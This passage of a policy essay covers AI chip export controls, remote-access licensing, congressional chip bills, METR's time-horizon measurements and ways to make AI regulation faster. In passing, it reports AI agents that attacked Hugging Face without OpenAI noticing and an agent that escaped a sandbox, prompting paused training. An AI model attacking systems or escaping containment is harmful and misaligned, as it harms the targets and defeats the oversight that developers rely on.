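Location checks would not have stopped Chinese companies from getting around the controls more simply, by renting chips that never enter China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

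BIS (2026) released a rule in mid-November to stop restricted companies from getting around the export controls in this way. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that later takes on such customers needs permission too. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to identify them, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

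The threshold of about 750 H100s is strict. A customer just below it would need ten months for a training run of 10^25 operations and more than eight years for one of 10^26. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had told data centres earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A data centre with 50,000 chips could have met that condition while renting 24,500 of them to Chinese customers, enough for 10^26 operations in about three months.

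The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres that share their work. That leaves a gap for a customer who rents 700 chips from each of 33 unconnected companies. BIS could argue that a joint training run links their data centres, but it would have to discover the run first, and the rule doesn't require the companies to combine their records.

The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. A data-centre company accused of breaking the rule before November would cite that advice in its defence.

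#### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon settle some of this. By 4 December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence act, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access, which would give the November rule a firmer basis in law. An earlier version described by Lau and colleagues would have made the ban permanent.
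- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies as well. Firms such as ASML could service restricted machines in China only with American permission.

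None of the three is law yet. Congress still has to pass the defence act, which it has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. In 2025 Congress dropped a similar measure from the act because of lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for U.S. government audits. This is good evidence that location checks are practical for customers who cooperate, but it doesn't show that they would work against a smuggler who controls the machine running the software.

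### Objections and replies

Monitoring reveals business secrets even if nobody reads a customer's code. A rival who knew how many chip-hours a laboratory had used could guess when the laboratory's next model would appear. Regulators can reduce the harm by setting high thresholds and by collecting quantities instead of content. Some chips have a protected area that could one day certify that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about it. In the products Ansari reviewed, this feature worked on only one chip at a time, so it could not certify a run on thousands. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. It seems reasonable to ask every large buyer where its chips are, but to ask what the chips are computing only when a developer needs a licence anyway.

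Security engineers worry that a mechanism that lets a regulator switch off chips could also let a criminal do so. Whoever stole the signing keys might stop thousands of computers in hospitals and banks at once. Intel designed SGX, a protected area in ordinary processors, for security, but it had one serious flaw after another. Supporters of the mechanism propose publishing the designs so that outsiders can look for flaws, and requiring several governments to sign each licence. A simpler option is a chip that reports its location but has no off switch. A regulator who finds the chip in the wrong place can stop further sales to the buyer.

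Leaving out the switch would also make the checks more acceptable abroad. The IAEA can inspect a reactor but can't shut it down remotely, and few governments would give the United States that power over their data centres. Hatz notes that if a group of advanced countries controls chips, it may deepen the divide between rich and poor countries. Critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime.

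Finally, controls may push other countries to build their own chip industries, which would remove the choke point. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very lax ones let smuggling continue. Experts disagree about how close China is to independence in chipmaking. Belfield puts it years or even decades away, while Cheung finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

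Supporters of controls reply that China was already investing heavily in its own chips and would be unlikely to stop if the controls ended. That is fair, but it doesn't apply to Brazil or Malaysia, which have much less reason to build a chip industry as long as they can buy reliable chips. Tracking burdens such countries much less than a ban, and BIS could offer to drop the new licence requirement for buyers who accept tracking.

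## Testing whether the rules can keep pace with AI

Washington took a year or more to act on the Megaspeed case, and in that time OpenAI and Anthropic each released several stronger models. Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe it as legal institutions' structural inability to keep up with technological change, and credit the idea to Moses (2007) and Marchant and colleagues (2011). Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, cite Downes (2009) for the similar point that laws change in small steps, each of which takes years.

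In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technology. Early on, governments can still change a technology's course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because it would still have to act before it knew what the harm would be.

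The EU ran into both problems. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and sorted AI systems by their intended use. That classification didn't suit general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add separate rules for them during the negotiations. The Act took more than three years to pass, yet one expert in Ojanen and colleagues' survey noted that many people still thought it was rushed and came too early.

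Another expert in the survey disputed that law always lags behind technology, arguing that regulation sets out a society's values and new technologies have to conform to them. That is true of a ban on discrimination in hiring, which applies to any software an employer might use, but much less true of a threshold of 10^25 operations or a list of required tests.

### Measuring how fast AI improves

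The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

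P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and b determines how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent completes a third of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and got the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but only 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. On the larger set of tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 18 months later, had one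 of 320 minutes. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its figures, but the mistake does not account for growth on this scale.

A time horizon describes how long tasks take people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. The agent's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of roughly its horizon length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster.

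The measure is least reliable for the strongest models. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. METR measured how long people took for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2024.

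The growth rate has held up well in another check. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That makes it less certain what a model can do today, but an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

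### Legal delays measured in doublings

If capability doubles every d months and a law takes m months to have an effect, capability grows by a factor of 2^(m / d) in the meantime. The table applies this formula to five legal delays, using both the four-month doubling time and METR's long-run figure of 196 days.

| Law and period | Delay | Growth at 4 months | Growth at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
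| California's SB 53, from signature to taking effect | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| New York's RAISE Act, from signature to taking effect | 12 months | 8 times | 4 times |
| Illinois' SB 315, from signature in July 2026 to audits in 2028 | 18 months | 23 times | 7 times |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force in August 2024 to the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 | 24 months | 64 times | 13 times |
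| EU AI Act, from entry into force to most duties for high-risk uses | 40 months | 1,000 times | 74 times |

The choice of doubling time matters most for long delays. Even with the 10% margin that ErnestScribbler found for the doubling time, growth over 24 months could be anywhere from 44 to 102 times, instead of 64, so the figures are best taken as orders of magnitude.

California's short delay shows that a legislature can act quickly. SB 53 was easier to introduce than a licence or an audit, since it mostly requires large developers to publish the kind of plans many had already written. Illinois needs longer partly because auditors have to become established before developers can hire them. The longest delay in the table is also partly political, since EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties by 16 months.

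A delay can also be useful if people act during it. Developers of general-purpose AI had formal duties under the AI Act from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them. But the table leaves out the years legislators spend drafting, so it understates how old a law's ideas are when enforcement begins.

### Why task length is not danger

How much harm a model can do depends on which tasks it can do, who uses it and how well potential victims have protected themselves, so a model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Ten minutes of good advice could be dangerous if it supplied the missing step in making a pathogen, while a week of work on accounting software is harmless. Danger may therefore stay flat while task length doubles several times, then rise sharply when models learn one particular skill.

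Tests also tend to overstate how well AI would do in real jobs, where instructions are vague and nobody can check the result automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data Google and OpenAI published about their own work. The tasks that AI completed with an 80% success rate took people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible assignments. Estimates extrapolated from the chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Researchers had expected some gap, because experts work faster than the people METR hires, but at most a tenfold one. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

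OpenAI's figures look different at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives these rough task lengths:

| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
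| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Such a curve always fits two points exactly, so this calculation can't test whether the curve is right. If it is right, the task length at a 50% success rate doubled about every five months, while the length at 80% barely changed. In that case, the improvement has greatly helped attackers who can tolerate failing half the time but has done little for companies that need dependable work.

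Progress is also uneven across subjects. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these subjects, which makes it easy to train models on them. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have accelerated as much.

In November, METR evaluated AI models on skills that matter for automating AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that the models did less well where they had to use judgement. The models designed tests, none of which METR staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who expects AI to change society slowly, was not surprised.

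These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon do research by itself. They apply less to cyberattacks, because a program can easily check whether a break-in worked, and developers can train AI most quickly on skills that are easy to check.

The same distinction applies to the argument that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that hospitals, schools and factories will take years to adopt it, which would give governments more time to deal with harms that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses. But a single laboratory can cause other harms, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers.

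### Signs that AI is speeding up its own development

Laws would fall much further behind AI if its progress kept accelerating. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own index of test results. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October to the use of AI, but considered this estimate very uncertain.

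At that rate, if a law takes a year to come into force, AI will advance in that time as much as it used to in two years. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

The result warrants caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of the acceleration, but METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers very little weight. An engineer who writes code much faster may still have to wait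 for experiments to finish.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. The worry is legitimate, because publishing a faster method of research would make the pacing problem worse. But removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about a company whose cooperation METR needs.

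Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls predictions this early outliers even among people who worry about AI taking control, most of whom expect that to take years. If either event happens within the six months, the audits in Illinois will begin about a year too late.

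In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks there is a somewhat less than even chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He sensibly wants any plan to work whether or not this happens. A legislature could prepare for both cases by writing rules now that become stricter only when agreed warning signs appear.

### How much time containment buys

Limits on the strongest models delay the risks only until someone outside the rules catches up. Open-weight models are a good measure of how long that takes because nobody can recall them. Epoch AI estimates that they are about four months behind the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

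A slow licensing process could use up all of this time. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and waits six months for a licence. If open-weight developers are four months behind and progress independently, they publish an equally capable model on 1 May, two months before the licensed one goes on sale. During those two months, attackers can use the capability without safeguards, and defenders can't yet buy the safeguarded version. If the open-weight developers are seven months behind, their model comes out on 1 August, one month after the licence is granted.

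The review would work better if open-weight developers depended on copying closed models. Many train their models partly on the answers of closed ones, which they can't collect until the closed model is available. In the most favourable case, the four-month lag would begin only in July, and the open-weight model would appear in November. The truth is probably in between, and may differ from one capability to another.

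Regulators can avoid the worst outcome by letting defenders use the model under supervision during the review. They can also set deadlines well below the lag. The 90-day limit in the earlier licensing example would leave at least a month to spare, but a refusal followed by a second application would not.

Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly organisations repair their systems. If they fixed half of the remaining vulnerable systems every month, about 6% would still be vulnerable after four months and less than 1% after seven. If they fixed half every three months, which is more realistic for hospitals with old equipment, 40% would be vulnerable after four months and 20% after seven. In that case, helping hospitals repair their systems faster would protect far more people than extending the restrictions by a few weeks.

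A rule could also lengthen the defenders' head start without delaying a model's release. Companies often test a model internally for weeks before they release it, and the rule could require them to tell software makers during that time about the vulnerabilities the model finds.

### What experts expected

Ojanen and colleagues asked European specialists in AI policy whether governments would keep up with AI. They used a policy Delphi, an anonymous survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreements rather than produce a single forecast. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions. In total, 29 people took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second.

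In the first round, 18 respondents (81%) thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. Only two industry respondents took part, and specialists with strong views about regulation may have been more willing to answer. The result is good evidence that informed Europeans were worried, but weak evidence that regulation will fall behind.

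The survey's ranking of remedies is more useful. Asked what would keep the AI Act up to date, 84% of the experts considered it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce it, and 78% chose updating it through secondary legislation. Fewer chose technology-neutral definitions or regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under official supervision, although EU institutions tend to emphasise both. The ranking suggests that competent enforcement will do more than elegant drafting to keep a law up to date.

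Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about the pace of progress. They think that until 2030 it could plausibly slow or level off (for instance, because data or energy runs short), continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Given that range, a government would be unwise to write any single forecast into law.

### Ways to make the rules faster

#### Updatable thresholds

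An official can change a threshold much faster than a legislature can pass a law. But when the European Commission changes the compute threshold, the European Parliament and the member governments have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 2.8 times in those six months. Changing the number doesn't help if the threshold measures the wrong thing, as compute thresholds increasingly do, so regulators also need the power to switch to another measure.

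#### Standing emergency powers

Officials can act within hours if the law already gives them the power, as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would. An order would still have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI noticed that its own agents were involved. Emergency powers work better against slower dangers, such as a planned release of model weights or a training run with weeks left.

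These orders are also easy to abuse. An order could expire after 14 days unless a court renewed it, and the government would have to show the court its evidence. This would leave enough time to test a model but not to keep a company the government dislikes closed for a year.

#### Expiry dates

Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law. An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces legislators to review the rules. It works well for a restriction because, if the danger proves imaginary, the restriction ends without a campaign against it.

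Automatic expiry works badly for basic protections. The June draft of the federal AI bill would have ended mandatory audits after three years. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, it would by then be about 500 times as long, and a deadlocked Congress could let the audits lapse by doing nothing. A better rule would keep the audits in force and require regular reviews of them. Congress could tie the reviews to measured progress, so that one takes place each time capability has doubled twice, instead of every three years.

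#### Faster regulators

Evaluations don't have to take long. METR usually needs one or two weeks to measure a new model's time horizon, and it completed its assessment at Anthropic in less time than it takes for time horizons to double. Governments are slower mainly because of hiring, procedures and limited access.

The tests also go out of date. METR announced in May that its tasks were too short for the strongest models, and published results from longer tasks in November. For six months, no one could tell the best models apart with the most widely used measure of AI progress. A regulator should therefore pay for the next set of tests before the current one goes out of date.

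Access is the other bottleneck. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR employees "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but that access depends on company policy, which can change. A law could give public inspectors the same access and let them read confidential evidence without publishing it. It could also require companies to report how much AI speeds up their research. OpenAI already publishes such figures and supports making these reports compulsory. If the reports showed the pace doubling within a few months, a regulator could shorten its deadlines before the next generation of models arrived.

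#### Stronger defences

Better defences help even when the law is late, because repaired flaws stay repaired. People can also build them without agreeing on how fast AI is improving. But stronger models will find flaws that earlier ones missed, so repairs will always be needed, and some capabilities may arrive before any defence exists.

### Slowing development itself

The growth in AI capability during a legal delay depends only on the delay divided by the doubling time, so slowing AI down has the same effect on that growth as speeding the law up. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in a 24-month delay. Halving the delay to 12 months or lengthening the doubling time to eight months reduces the growth to eightfold. Unlike a faster legislature, a slowdown also gives safety researchers more time.

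People in the industry have increasingly called for one. Constantin dates the employees' appeal for international coordination to July 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others. WLRN reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei. Christiano later went further and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

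OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

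These pauses gave the companies time to repair their safeguards but hardly slowed AI progress. At four months per doubling, a two-week halt to all progress would prevent about 8% growth. METR was at Anthropic from mid-August to late October and still found the company improving about twice as fast as before. A company that pauses alone also has to worry about its rivals and, increasingly, its shareholders, since Anthropic went public in the autumn.

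President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. On 14 September he wrote that the regulation these executives wanted would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord, which calls for companies to check their models but does not call for a slowdown.

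Trump has a point that industries rarely ask for limits on themselves. But suspicion of the companies' motives is not enough to dismiss the concern, because employees, outside researchers and competitors who agree on little else have also raised it.

Sceptics of rapid progress have a better objection, which is that a long slowdown would delay useful medicines and tools to prevent something that, if Naam is right, isn't about to happen. Governments could reduce the risk of a needless delay by agreeing in advance on the conditions for a slowdown. For example, large new training runs might have to wait for approval if independent evaluators found that AI had doubled the pace of research at several companies and that people could no longer monitor the newest models. If Naam is right, those conditions would not be met for years, and until then the agreement would require little of developers beyond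 the measurements.
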